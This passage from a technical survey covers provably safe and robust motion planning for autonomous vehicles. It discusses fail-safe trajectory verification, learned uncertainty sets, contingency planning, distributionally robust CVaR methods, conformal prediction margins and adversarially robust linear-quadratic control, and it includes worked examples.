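They also use the distance at which the car can still swerve into the next lane. Moving 3.5 m sideways at 8 m/s² takes 0.94 s, plus 0.3 s for the steering to react. At 13.9 m/s the car covers 17 m in that time but needs 28 m to stop, so it can start swerving later than braking. The 17 m figure is optimistic because a car that accelerates sideways all the way is still moving sideways at 7.5 m/s when it reaches the next lane. The distance only indicates when a swerve may be possible, and the car still needs a complete trajectory that straightens out again.

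### Finding the fail-safe trajectory in milliseconds

Planning around obstacles is normally a non-convex problem, so a solver can get stuck in a poor solution or take too long. Pek and Althoff split it into two convex problems. The first plans motion along the lane and limits the position to $s(t)\le s_{\max}(t)$, where $s_{\max}(t)$ is the nearest point that a road user ahead could occupy at time $t$. The second takes the resulting speeds as given and plans sideways motion with a linear model. It represents the car by three circles and limits how far each can move left and right.

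The program first checks whether braking alone avoids all the regions, because passengers tend to prefer it. If it doesn't, the program computes the sideways acceleration needed to swerve and uses the rest of the grip for braking. For example, if the car would reach a region in 1.5 s and the steering needs 0.3 s, 1.2 s remain to move sideways. Moving 3.5 m in that time takes $2\cdot3.5/1.2^2=4.9$ m/s². With a total grip of 8 m/s², the friction circle leaves 6.3 m/s² for braking.

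The safe distance grows with the square of the speed, but the solver accepts only linear constraints. Pek and Althoff therefore replace the curve of distance against speed with straight lines between points on it. These lines lie above the curve, so the car keeps slightly more distance than it needs. For example, a single line between 10 and 15 m/s adds at most 0.8 m to the braking distance at 4 m/s².

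The method fixes the speeds before it plans the sideways motion, so it can miss an escape route that requires changing both together. The check then rejects a safe plan, and the car falls back on its previous escape route.

### The driving tests

Pek and Althoff report that the car remained safe in all 127 driving experiments, three of which they describe in detail. The car's computer ran at a reduced clock speed of 1.2 GHz to save energy and limit heat.

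The first test used the bad planner, which picked random target speeds, steered from side to side with random frequency and amplitude, and did not react to a foam car standing in the lane. The BMW reached about 10 m/s. Seven seconds into the intended trajectory, it switched to the fail-safe trajectory and stopped just in front of the foam car. One check took 13 ms.

In the second experiment, a simulated car started about 45 m ahead in the next lane, cut in and braked as hard as it could. The BMW, driving at 12.6 m/s, swerved onto the hard shoulder with a sideways acceleration of up to 4.1 m/s². In the third, a foam pedestrian stood at the edge of the lane while the software treated it as walking into the road at 1.5 m/s. The BMW moved into the left lane, passed the pedestrian and stopped. Its sideways acceleration reached 4.8 m/s², the highest in any experiment. The checks took 26 ms and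 23 ms respectively.

These tests show that a real car can follow the fail-safe trajectories and that the computation is fast enough. They provide little evidence about perception, because the moving car was simulated and the pedestrian's speed was an input. The proof assumes that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view and follows its trajectory exactly. Pek and Althoff mention that enlarging the obstacles could allow for tracking errors, as the tube does on the Munich race car, but they do not develop the idea.

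Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, adds scenes from recorded city traffic, including a left turn at a junction, lane changes in dense traffic and pedestrians crossing without right of way. He reports that the car executed only safe trajectories in all scenarios, even when the planner ignored other road users completely or used machine learning. But the recorded road users cannot react to the car, so these scenes do not show how following drivers would cope with its sudden stops.

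### How often the check would have intervened

Even a safe check would be useless if it constantly stopped the car. To measure how often it would do so, Pek and Althoff recorded four manual drives of a 17 km route near Munich in afternoon traffic. They later ran the check on the recordings, treating the driver's current commands as the intended plan. Prediction took 20.1 ms on average and the fail-safe planner 16.1 ms.

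In the drive with the most interventions, the check rejected 101 of 6,157 plans, or 1.64%. Pek and Althoff examined each case by hand:

| Reason for the rejection | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian stepped onto the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | No |
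| Solver found no trajectory although one existed | 14 | No |
| Vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | No |

Slightly more than half of the rejections were unnecessary. One situation can cause several consecutive rejections, so there were fewer than 101 separate incidents behind the 101 rejections. All seven rejections in the last row came from a single vehicle that turned into a car park. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by 30%.

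A rate measured on a human driver does not apply directly to a learned planner. A planner trained to keep the safe distance would avoid the most common justified rejection, while one that copies human driving would probably also copy the short distances. The car never carried out the fail-safe trajectories in these drives, so the rate does not include their effects, such as a driver behind braking late.

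### Lawful behaviour covers too much and too little

The 33 rejections over right of way illustrate a common objection to worst-case prediction, that it makes a car too cautious. In one case the driver wanted to turn right while an oncoming car waited to turn left into the same road. The oncoming car had to give way, but the prediction did not include that rule and assumed the car could turn at any time, so a vehicle relying on it would have waited unnecessarily.

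Adding the rule would remove these rejections, but the guarantee would then depend on oncoming drivers actually giving way. Each added rule shrinks the predicted regions and creates one more way for a real driver to leave them. SPOT can drop a rule for anyone who visibly breaks it, but the fail-safe trajectory in force at that moment still relies on the rule, and there may be no time for another trajectory.

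Pek and Althoff criticise RSS because it assumes that others follow common-sense rules, which may prove wrong, and because it lacks a formal specification for checking trajectories. The lack of a formal specification is a real difference from their own method. Their criticism of the assumption, however, applies in part to their method too, which also relies on others following rules, although it considers larger sets of possible behaviour. A pedestrian can still be injured in a collision where the car had the right of way.

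### Learning another driver's range of control

A planner can observe what a particular driver does instead of relying on what drivers may do. *Robust Predictive Motion Planning by Learning Obstacle Uncertainty* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car whose tyres allow accelerations of ±8 m/s² but whose driver uses only ±2 m/s². Over a planning horizon of 2.5 s, the position uncertainty in each direction is $\tfrac12\cdot8\cdot2.5^2=25$ m with the tyres' range and 6.25 m with the driver's.

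Their planner estimates the accelerations $u_i$ of the other car from changes in its velocity and looks for the smallest set that contains them all. The physical limits form a polygon $\{u: Hu\le\mathbf 1\}$. The planner shifts this polygon by $y$ and moves its sides inwards, with a vector $\theta$ that gives the position of each side, by solving

$$\min_{y,\theta,\rho}\ \mathbf 1^{\top}\theta+\rho\quad\text{subject to}\quad Hu_i-Hy\le\theta\ \text{ for all } i,\quad Hy\le(1-\rho)\mathbf 1,\quad 0\le\theta\le\rho\mathbf 1,\quad 0\le\rho\le1.$$

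The first constraint keeps every observation inside the set, and the others keep the set inside the physical limits. All terms are linear, so the problem is a linear program. In one dimension, the result is the observed range. With physical limits of ±8 m/s² and observations of −1, 0.5 and 2 m/s², the solution is $y=0.5$ and $\theta=(0.19,\,0.19)$, which gives the interval from −1 to 2 m/s².

In two dimensions, the learned set keeps the side directions of the original polygon and may be larger than necessary. The convex hull, the smallest convex shape around the observations, would be the tightest alternative, but it has many corners. Prediction took between 12 and 23 s with the convex hull of 500 observations, compared with about 36 ms with a square. To keep the linear program small, the planner can update the previous set with each new observation, which takes about 2 ms.

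Zhou and colleagues compared three planners in 300 simulations with two robot-sized cars. The controlled car had to reach a target without hitting the other car or the edge of the driving area. The table gives the results for the 2.5 s horizon, with the success rate counted among the runs without a collision:

| Prediction of the other car | Runs without collision | Target reached in time | Smallest gap |
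|---|---|---|---|
| Learned range | 100% | 100% | 5.7 cm |
| Full physical range | 98.3% | 65.1% | 13.2 cm |
| Constant velocity | 40.3% | 100% | 1.0 cm |

The worst-case planner failed to reach its target in about a third of its collision-free runs. It also collided in a few other runs, because its overly cautious prediction left so little space that the car hit the edge of the area.

The planner also drove a small robot car on a track with a second robot car, which swung its front wheels to make its path harder to predict. The controlled car passed the second car twice in the opposite direction, overtook it, and moved aside when the second car approached from behind at twice the speed. None of the three experiments ended in a collision. Each planning step averaged 64 ms. The speeds were below 1 m/s, and a motion-capture system measured both cars' positions almost without error.

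### Before enough data has arrived

Zhou and colleagues state that their method has no theoretical guarantee of safety. Apart from a few artificial observations used to start it, the learned set contains only what the other driver has already done. The starting set is small, so the first predictions barely differ from those of the constant-velocity planner, which collided in most of its runs. In the robot tests, the set stopped growing after about four seconds.

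Observing a driver for longer does not necessarily help. If the driver keeps a steady speed for ten minutes, every observed acceleration is zero and the learned set shrinks to a single point. Suppose the planner allows ±0.2 m/s² and the driver then brakes at 5 m/s². After 2.5 s the braking car is 15.6 m behind where it would have been at constant speed, but the prediction allowed for only 0.6 m. The set grows one step after the braking starts, but by then the following car may be too close. Under the safe-distance rule, the following car would have kept enough room from the start.

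With many observations, the learned set is a good approximation with high confidence, but this statistical result assumes that the driver's range stays constant and that successive accelerations are independent draws from the same distribution. Drivers don't behave like that, since someone braking now will most likely still be braking a quarter of a second later. Zhou and colleagues themselves call these assumptions stringent.

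The designer can instead start with the full physical range, which makes the prediction safe from the first moment. But a set that only grows can never become smaller than that range, so the planner would gain nothing from its observations. Zhou and colleagues also tested a version that discards old observations. Its set can shrink again after a driver calms down, but it also loses the evidence that the same driver braked hard a minute earlier.

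### Two plans with a common beginning

A planner can also reduce conservatism by changing what the plan has to achieve, without shrinking the set. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the field into reactive methods, which switch to a fallback after recognising a problem, and proactive methods, which prepare for several outcomes before it is clear which one will occur. They find that engineers mostly use reactive methods for faults inside the car and increasingly use proactive ones for interactions with other road users.

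A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a van parked 70 m ahead that may pull out and block the lane. A single plan that avoids the possible blockage has to include stopping, so a planner that values comfort will start braking gently at once. A contingency planner computes two plans that begin with the same commands, one in which the van stays parked and one in which it pulls out. Braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop, so it can hold its speed for another second before the two plans must differ. By then it may be clear whether the van will pull out.

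*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with learned control sets. The nominal plan assumes that other cars keep their velocity, and the contingency plan avoids everywhere those cars could go with the accelerations in the learned set. Both plans cover 4 s and share the first 0.4 s. The check on the BMW also adds an escape route, but only after the planner has finished the intended plan. This method optimises both plans together, so it can change the nominal plan early to keep the escape route comfortable.

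The learned set is an ellipse that grows only when a driver accelerates, brakes or swerves in a way that lies outside it. In simulations that included dense motorway traffic from recorded American data, Yang and colleagues compared these planners:

| Planner | Collision rate | Smallest gap | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans, learned set | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.3 m/s |
| Two plans, worst-case set | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.8 m/s |
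| One plan, learned set | 0% | 5.61 m | 14.3 m/s |
| Constant-velocity prediction | 27% | 0.31 m | 19.9 m/s |

When both planners used the same rules for learning the set, the one with two plans was 5 m/s faster than the one with a single plan. Part of the difference may come from their different solvers. The 27.27% collision rate in the last row equals three in eleven, which suggests a small number of runs. Zero collisions in eleven runs would still be compatible with a true rate above 20%.

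Yang and colleagues prove that their planner is recursively feasible, but only if every driver stays inside the learned set and the set stays the same for longer than the planning horizon. The guarantee lapses when a driver does something new, which is when it would be most useful. In the simulations, they deliberately started with a set that was too small, covering accelerations of ±0.2 m/s² lengthwise and ±0.1 m/s² sideways. If the optimisation fails, the car follows the rest of its previous plan or, as a last resort, makes an emergency stop.

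### From the test car to production

Pek did his research with BMW, which also supported the driving tests. Separating the planner from the check suits a car maker because the company can retrain the planner whenever it has new data, while the check stays the same and goes through certification once. RSS follows the same pattern, since its rules detect a dangerous distance and prescribe a response, such as braking, regardless of the planner.

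According to Pek and Althoff, lawmakers would first have to define what legal safety requires of an automated car, and manufacturers could then certify the check against that definition. If the rules changed later, only the prediction of lawful behaviour would need updating. For future work, Pek proposes a version of the check that meets ASIL D, the strictest level of the car industry's functional safety standard. Pek also proposes making sure that the car can follow its trajectories despite disturbances and further improving the check's performance.

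## Planning with learned predictions that may be wrong

The regions in the BMW check contain everything another driver may lawfully do, so they soon fill the road. A learned predictor gives a much narrower forecast, such as a car's likely position in two seconds, but it can be wrong. A planner can keep an extra margin to allow for this. Distributionally robust optimisation derives the margin from a set of probability distributions around the predicted one, and conformal prediction derives it from the predictor's past errors.

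### A risk map for predicted traffic

Hakobyan and Yang (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Risk Map for Learning-Based Motion Planning and Control*, start from a predictor that learns during the drive. Gaussian process regression estimates another vehicle's next commands from its recent states and commands. A model of the vehicle turns these estimates into a mean position and a covariance for each future step. The forecast is poor at first, when there are few observations, and whenever the vehicle turns suddenly.

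The risk map assigns a collision risk to every position the robot might occupy. Suppose a predictor gives ten equally likely positions for an oncoming car, and in two of them the car crosses the edge of the planned path, by 0.1 m and 0.5 m. A limit on the collision probability treats these two cases alike. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For the worst 20% it is 0.3 m here, and if the larger intrusion were 5 m, it would be 2.55 m. For a loss $L$ and a share $\alpha$ of worst outcomes,

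$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_z\left\{z+\frac{\mathbb E[\max(L-z,0)]}{\alpha}\right\}.$$

The best $z$ is the threshold where the worst outcomes begin, and the second term adds their average excess over it.

If the predicted distribution is wrong, so is its CVaR. A distributionally robust planner therefore considers an ambiguity set, a set of probability distributions close to the predicted one, and uses the largest CVaR that any of them gives. The Wasserstein distance measures how close two distributions are. If each distribution is a pile of sand, it is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other:

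$$W(P,Q)=\min\ \mathbb E\,\|y-y'\|,$$

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing positions $y$ from $P$ with positions $y'$ from $Q$. Moving all the probability by 5 cm and moving 1% of it by 5 m both give a distance of 0.05 m.

Suppose the ambiguity radius is 0.05 m, the loss changes at most one for one with the other car's position, and only the worst 20% of outcomes count. The most harmful shift moves only those outcomes. Moving a fifth of the probability by $d$ metres uses $0.2\,d$ of the radius, so $d$ is at most $0.05/0.2=0.25$ m, and the margin grows by at most 0.25 m. If only the worst 5% count, the same radius could add 1 m.

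Hakobyan and Yang use a version of the distance that squares each movement before averaging, which gives long movements more weight. At 0.1 m, the largest radius they use on the road, the worst 5% can then move by $0.1/\sqrt{0.05}=0.45$ m instead of 2 m.

Because the ambiguity set contains infinitely many distributions, Hakobyan and Yang use a semidefinite program, a convex problem with matrix constraints, to compute an upper bound on the largest CVaR. The bound covers every distribution with a nearby mean and covariance, whatever its shape, so it is cautious even when the set's radius is zero. If the loss rises one-for-one with the uncertain variable, the worst 5% of outcomes average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean for a normal distribution and 4.4 for the worst distribution with the same mean and variance.

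They tested the map in a simulation of a car-like robot on a motorway with two other vehicles. The planner grows a tree of short random path segments and keeps only those where the risk is below a limit. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs with slightly disturbed predictions:

| Ambiguity radius | Collision probability | Path cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 m | 5.2% | 3,223 |
| 0.01 m | 3.4% | 3,224 |
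| 0.05 m | 2.8% | 3,303 |
| 0.1 m | 2.4% | 3,796 |

The first centimetre reduces collisions by about a third with almost no increase in cost. The last five centimetres raise the cost by 15%, and the further reduction in collisions is within the statistical noise of 1,000 runs. A run counts as a collision if any position planned up to a second ahead is too close to the other vehicle's actual position at that time, even if the robot later changes its plan. The rates therefore probably overstate real collisions.

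At a simulated junction, another vehicle seemed about to turn right but turned left. A planner that ignored uncertainty and one that limited the collision probability both failed to find a path. With the risk map, the robot got through safely at every radius, including 0.1 mm. A radius that small cannot explain the difference, which probably came from the cautious bound. The planner that limited the collision probability also had to enlarge the vehicle to an octagon.

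In a third simulation, a small service robot moved among three obstacles, and the radius had a larger effect. A controller that limited the CVaR of 100 samples, with no ambiguity set, collided in 5.6% of runs. With the risk map, the collision rate fell to 3.4% at a radius of 0.01 mm, 0.5% at 0.1 mm and 0.1% at 1 cm. The cost rose from 3.7 without the ambiguity set to 5.7, 18.4 and 30.7 at these radii. Solving the semidefinite program at every step would have taken too long, so a neural network approximated the map. At the largest radius, the network classified unsafe cases as safe in 0.08% of random tests, close to the robot's 0.1% collision rate.

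### A filter for sampled predictions

Many learned predictors produce a few possible trajectories instead of a mean and a covariance. *Distributionally Robust CVaR-Based Safety Filtering for Motion Planning in Uncertain Environments* (Safaoui and Summers, 2023) presents a safety filter for such predictors, which uses the worst 20% and the 0.05 m radius from the example above. The filter accepts a trajectory from any planner. For each obstacle and time step, it computes a straight line that the robot must not cross, and MPC then finds the trajectory nearest to the planner's that stays on the safe side of all the lines.

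In the paper's example, the robot and the obstacle are discs, each with a radius of 0.3 m, with 1.01 m of free space between them. The obstacle's predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.1 m in each direction, so the worst 20% of positions are on average about 0.14 m closer to the robot than the mean. The ambiguity radius is divided by this 20% tail probability, so a radius of 0.05 m adds 0.25 m. Subtracting the 0.1 m of risk that the filter tolerates leaves a margin of 0.29 m. With an ambiguity radius of 0.2 m, the margin would be 1.04 m, slightly more than the free space, and the filter would reject the robot's position.

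Safaoui and Summers simulated a head-on encounter, an overtaking manoeuvre and a crossing, 300 times each. When the filter used only the average prediction, the worst collision had an overlap of about 0.45 m. With CVaR alone the worst overlap was 0.22 m, and with the ambiguity set there were no collisions. However, zero collisions in 300 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 1%. The obstacle's real movements came from a distribution with heavier tails than the predicted one, but the two were only about 1.5 cm apart in Wasserstein distance along each axis, well within the ambiguity set's 5 cm radius.

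The solver takes 0.24 ms per line with 50 samples and 2.6 ms with 500, but the modelling software around it raises these times to 9 and 73 ms. Three obstacles over ten time steps require 30 lines, which take 0.27 s even with 50 samples. This is longer than the simulated control step of 0.2 s, so a real car would have to call the solver directly.

A fixed radius is too large when the predictor is accurate and too small when it is not. *Addressing Behavior Model Inaccuracies for Safe Motion Control in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Sung, Kim and Hovakimyan, 2024) presents a method that adjusts the radius during the drive. It compares each new measurement of another car with the behaviour model's prediction to work out the difference between the assumed and actual commands. If the model assumes constant speed and the car brakes at 3 m/s², the difference is 3 m/s², and a two-second forecast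 is 6 m off. The controller corrects its estimate of the car's current state and sets the radius according to the model's recent accuracy. Sung and colleagues report fewer collisions and a 54% shorter average computing time in driving simulations. However, the radius can grow only after the other driver starts doing something unexpected.

### Learning the ambiguity set from data

Theory can give a radius large enough that the Wasserstein set contains the true distribution with a stated confidence. Safaoui and Summers consider this radius too conservative and recommend tuning it in experiments instead. Gracia, Ho and colleagues write in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) that, to their knowledge, all earlier tree-growing planners with Wasserstein sets also used a tuned radius. They compute the radius from data, but for disturbances to the robot's own motion among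 fixed obstacles, not for the movements of other drivers.

The robot has linear dynamics and a feedback controller, so, as with the Munich race car, the error between its real and planned states does not depend on the plan. The planner can therefore learn the error distribution once and reuse it for every plan and map. It uses recorded trajectories to build ambiguity sets for 20 selected time steps. Because the feedback is stable, the distribution settles over time, and the planner can derive the sets for all other steps from these 20 by using a somewhat larger radius. With 99.9% confidence, the true distribution lies within its set at every time step, however long the drive.

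One part of the radius is

$$\phi\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}},$$

where $\phi$ is the largest distance between two possible errors, $N$ the number of trajectories and $\beta$ the probability that this part of the bound fails. For $\phi=1$ m and $\beta=0.001$, it is 5.9 cm with 1,000 trajectories and 0.2 mm with the 100 million that Gracia and colleagues used. The other part covers the average difference between a finite sample and the true distribution, and it shrinks very slowly when the state has many variables. With eight variables, halving it takes roughly 256 times as much data. Gracia and colleagues therefore learn separate sets for the quantities that the limits involve, such as the two position coordinates.

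To check a planned state, the planner calculates the most probability that could move into the obstacles when the total movement, measured as probability times distance, is limited to a set radius. Suppose it represents the error by 100 points with 1% probability each, and the three points nearest to an obstacle are 5, 10 and 15 cm away. Moving the first into the obstacle uses $0.01\times5=0.05$ cm of the radius, the second 0.1 cm and the third 0.15 cm. A radius of 0.2 cm is enough to move the first two points and a third of the last one's probability, so the worst-case collision probability is 2.33%. This check is exact but slow. A faster check draws a circle that contains enough probability and requires the circle to be clear of obstacles. The planner can also combine the two by using the circle first and then deciding from experience whether the exact check is worth the time.

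In the main tests, a simulated robot with four state variables had up to 300 s to find a path. The allowed collision probability was apparently 1% per time step. The table gives the success rate and average planning time with normally distributed noise. The baseline planner uses only the mean and covariance:

| Environment | Mean and covariance | Circle only | Combined check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 100%, 0.01 s | 100%, 0.01 s | 100%, 4.5 s |
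| Random obstacles | 13%, 0.9 s | 75%, 3.8 s | 81%, 15 s |
| Passage, width 0.5 | 100%, 0.4 s | 100%, 0.1 s | 100%, 13 s |
| Passage, width 0.3 | 0% | 100%, 0.3 s | 100%, 24 s |
| Passage, width 0.18 | 0% | 0% | 97%, 84 s |

With noise of a different shape, the baseline also failed in the passage of width 0.5, while the combined check always found a path, taking 28 s on average. Planning for a simulated drone with eight state variables and an allowed risk of 2% took 4 to 10 s. Between 99 and 100% of simulated runs along the plans were safe.

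These times suit a plan made before departure, since a car at 30 m/s covers 120 m in 4 s. The method also needs a very large amount of data. If each of the 100 million trajectories lasted four seconds, recording them would take almost 13 years of continuous driving. A developer would probably use a simulator instead, and the guarantee would then hold only if the simulator reproduced the real disturbances. The 99.9% confidence applies to the learned distribution, not to the drive. A 1% risk limit per step allows a large total risk over 100 steps, although the risk in the simulated plans was much lower.

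*Learn-To-Propagate* (Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to nonlinear vehicles. Its planner learns ambiguity sets from samples of the starting state and the disturbance, then passes them through the vehicle model step by step. Each step can multiply a set's radius by the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the model can increase the distance between two states. With a factor of 1.1, a radius of 1 cm can grow to 2.6 cm after 10 steps and to 1.17 m after 50, before counting new disturbances. The planner therefore stops at selected points, simulates many drives up to each of them, learns a new, tighter set there and starts a new search tree.

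Figueiredo and colleagues prove that any plan the method returns keeps the collision probability below the chosen limit at every step and reaches the target with the chosen probability. Both guarantees hold jointly with a confidence level that the designer sets in advance. The researchers believe their planner is the first to offer such a guarantee for nonlinear systems with unknown distributions. The proof requires a correct vehicle model and disturbances that are independent from one step to the next. A steady crosswind or a long icy stretch violates independence because the same disturbance acts at many steps in a row.

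### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction sets a margin from the predictor's past errors, without an ambiguity radius or a model of the distribution. For example, the designer can sort the errors from 99 past runs and use the 95th smallest as the margin. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 99 old errors and the new one are equally likely in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take each of the 100 places in the ranking, so with 95% probability it is among the first 95 and no larger than the margin.

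For $n$ past errors ranked from smallest to largest and coverage $c$, the margin is the error with rank $\lceil (n+1)c\rceil$. With 19 errors, the margin for 95% coverage is the largest error, and with fewer, no finite margin guarantees that coverage. The predictor can be any neural network, because the argument uses only the ranking of its errors.

A predictor makes a forecast for every time step, so each run produces many errors. The designer can reduce them to one figure by taking the largest, so that the margin holds for the whole run at once. Alternatively, the designer can divide the 5% allowed failure rate among the steps. With 20 steps, each may fail in 0.25% of cases, which requires at least 399 past runs. Consecutive errors within a run cannot replace separate runs because they resemble each other, so a hundred errors from one lane change provide little information about errors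 at the next junction.

Safaoui and Summers mention a planner by Lindemann and colleagues that finds such prediction regions and keeps an MPC plan clear of them. They criticise limits on collision probability in general because these do not depend on how severe the remaining cases are. With 95% coverage, the other 5% of errors may exceed the margin by a few centimetres or by the width of a lane. A CVaR estimate would show the difference but would need enough data on rare cases.

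The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs the designer might have collected. The margin's true coverage varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. With 9,999 past runs, this falls to 0.2 points.

### When the traffic changes

A predictor calibrated in light traffic makes different errors on a street full of children, so the calibration data and the new data are no longer exchangeable. Suppose the calibration data contain no runs past a school, and the error exceeds the margin in 5% of ordinary runs but in 30% of runs past a school. If one run in five now passes a school, the overall failure rate is $0.8\times5\%+0.2\times30\%=10\%$, but the rate for runs past a school is still 30%.

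A designer who can bound the change in advance can choose a larger margin to allow for it. If at most 2% of the probability has moved to new kinds of situations, coverage falls by at most 2 percentage points, so setting the margin at the 97th smallest of 99 errors still gives 95% coverage. For a 5% change, the margin would need 100% coverage under the original conditions, which no finite sample can guarantee.

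The Wasserstein distance helps when errors grow slightly in many runs. If the new error distribution is within $\varepsilon$ metres of the old one in this distance, the probability that an error exceeds the old margin by more than $s$ metres is at most $\varepsilon/s$ higher than the old probability of exceeding the margin. With $\varepsilon=0.02$ m and $s=1$ m, the difference is at most 2 percentage points, so the 97th smallest error plus 1 m would keep 95% coverage under any change of that size. The extra metre is large compared with an average change of 2 cm because the bound must also hold if a few runs account for the whole change.

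Other methods, such as the calibrated filter of Huriot and colleagues (2026), correct the margin while the car is driving and need no limit on the change. They guarantee a failure rate over the long run and react only after failures. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.01, their update rule lowers the permitted error rate by 0.95 percentage points after each failure. Starting at 5%, the rate takes six failures in a row to reach zero, where the margin is at its maximum. If those failures are serious prediction errors, the car may crash before then.

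### When the planner changes the traffic

The margin can also change how other road users behave. A car that passes 3 m away from pedestrians hardly affects them, so the predictor appears accurate. If the designer then reduces the margin, the car passes closer, and people stop, hurry or step aside in ways missing from the old data.

As a simple example, suppose that when the car drives with a margin of $m$ metres, 95% of runs have an error of at most $q(m)=2-0.5\,m$ metres. At a margin of 3 m this error bound is 0.5 m, so the designer sets the margin to 0.5 m. The bound then rises to 1.75 m, and the guarantee fails. Recalibrating after each round brings the margin closer to 1.33 m, where it equals the bound, but the margin is too small in every second round along the way. If each metre of margin changed the bound by more than a metre, the margin would swing further from the solution each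 time, so convergence again depends on the small-gain condition, here for a feedback loop that includes pedestrians.

The designer can avoid the unsafe rounds by allowing for the reaction in advance. Suppose that the error rises by at most $K$ metres for each metre the margin shrinks. The new margin $m'$ must then cover the old error plus the largest possible reaction, $m'\ge q(m)+K(m-m')$, which gives

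$$m'=\frac{q(m)+K\,m}{1+K}.$$

The table compares the two procedures, using $K=1$ as a cautious estimate of the true value of 0.5. All figures are in metres:

| Round | Margin without allowance | Error at that margin | Margin with allowance | Error at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.13 | 1.44 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 1.44 | 1.36 | 1.32 |

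With the allowance, the margin is large enough in every round and approaches the same final value. However, the designer has to know $K$ before the car drives with the smaller margin, and cannot estimate it from data collected with the old one. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about how people react, much as the BMW check depends on an assumption about which rules they follow. The Stanford car avoided this assumption by preparing for any move the other driver could make, but this made it swerve needlessly.

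### A 95% guarantee over a million runs

If every run has 95% coverage, the prediction error will exceed the margin in about 50,000 of a million runs. If a fleet uses one margin calibrated on only 99 runs, the number could easily be between 20,000 and 90,000, because every car repeats the same calibration error.

Most of these failures do not end in a collision. A collision happens only if the other road user deviates towards the car, the plan uses the whole margin, and the next plan comes too late. If one failure in a thousand led to a collision, a million runs would still produce 50 collisions. The fraction of failures that lead to a collision depends on the traffic and the rest of the car's software, and conformal prediction does not bound it.

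The designer would need 99.9999% coverage to expect no more than one failure in a million runs. That requires at least 999,999 past runs, all exchangeable with the next one, and with exactly that many, the margin is the largest error among them. Roads, seasons and the planning software would change while a fleet recorded so many runs, so the oldest runs would no longer be exchangeable with the next one.

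## The cost of designing for a worst-case adversary

A worst-case design needs no statistics on rare failures, but it prepares the car for an adversary even when the car meets only random gusts and bumps. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much average performance a controller loses when it is designed to withstand an adversary. The calculation applies to linear-quadratic control, which uses a linear model and measures performance by the sum of squared errors and squared control inputs.

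### Average noise and the worst disturbance

Take again a car that drifts from its lane centre. Let $x_t$ be the error, $u_t$ the steering correction and $w_t$ random noise with mean zero and variance one:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad u_t=-k\,x_t.$$

If error and control count equally, the average cost per step is the long-run mean of $x^2+u^2$, which works out as

$$J(k)=\frac{1+k^2}{1-(1-k)^2}.$$

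The average cost is lowest at $k=0.618$, where it is 1.618. The worst-case gain from disturbance to error (the H-infinity norm) is $1/k$ for $k$ up to 1, so it is also 1.618 there. Raising $k$ to 0.8 increases the average cost by about 6%, to 1.708, and cuts the worst-case gain by 23%, to 1.25. Reducing the gain further raises the average cost more steeply. At $k=1$ the controller removes the whole error at every step, which brings the gain down to 1, the lowest possible value, but raises the average cost to 2.

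The controller with the lowest average cost can be robust. If it measures the full state directly, it has guaranteed margins of 60 degrees of phase and 6 dB of gain, so it tolerates some delay and a factor-of-two error in the strength of its commands. Most real controllers have to estimate part of the state from noisy measurements, usually with a Kalman filter. Adding this filter to the controller gives linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) proved that LQG control has no guaranteed margins, using an example with only two state variables. With unit weights, the example's feedback loop becomes unstable if the control acts about 6% more strongly than the model assumes, and other weights make the margin even smaller.

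H-infinity control protects against such errors by minimising the worst-case gain, but Lee and colleagues describe it as overly conservative, because real disturbances seldom match the worst case.

### Random noise plus an adversary

Lee and colleagues combine the two designs by adding an adversary's push $\delta_t$ to the noise and limiting its average energy:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t+\delta_t,\qquad \frac1T\sum_t\|\delta_t\|^2\le\varepsilon.$$

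The adversary knows the state and all the noise so far, including the current $w_t$, but not the future noise. The controller minimises the average cost under the adversary's best strategy. With $\varepsilon=0$ this is the ordinary linear-quadratic problem, and without noise it is the H-infinity problem.

To solve it, Lee and colleagues first replace the energy limit with a price, so that the adversary pays $\gamma^2$ for each unit of energy. Working backwards from the end of the drive, they obtain a formula for both sides' best moves at every step. Over a long drive these settle to a constant feedback $u_t=Kx_t$, with

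$$K=-(R+B^{\top}MB)^{-1}B^{\top}MA,\qquad M=P+P(\gamma^2I-P)^{-1}P,$$

$$P=Q+A^{\top}MA-A^{\top}MB(R+B^{\top}MB)^{-1}B^{\top}MA.$$

$Q$ and $R$ are the weights on error and control. $P$ gives the future cost of a state, and $M$ is that cost plus what the adversary can add to it. The penalty on the adversary's energy is $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ grows, $M$ approaches $P$ and the solution approaches the ordinary controller. The smallest $\gamma$ for which a solution exists gives the H-infinity controller. A binary search adjusts $\gamma$ until the adversary uses exactly the energy $\varepsilon$.

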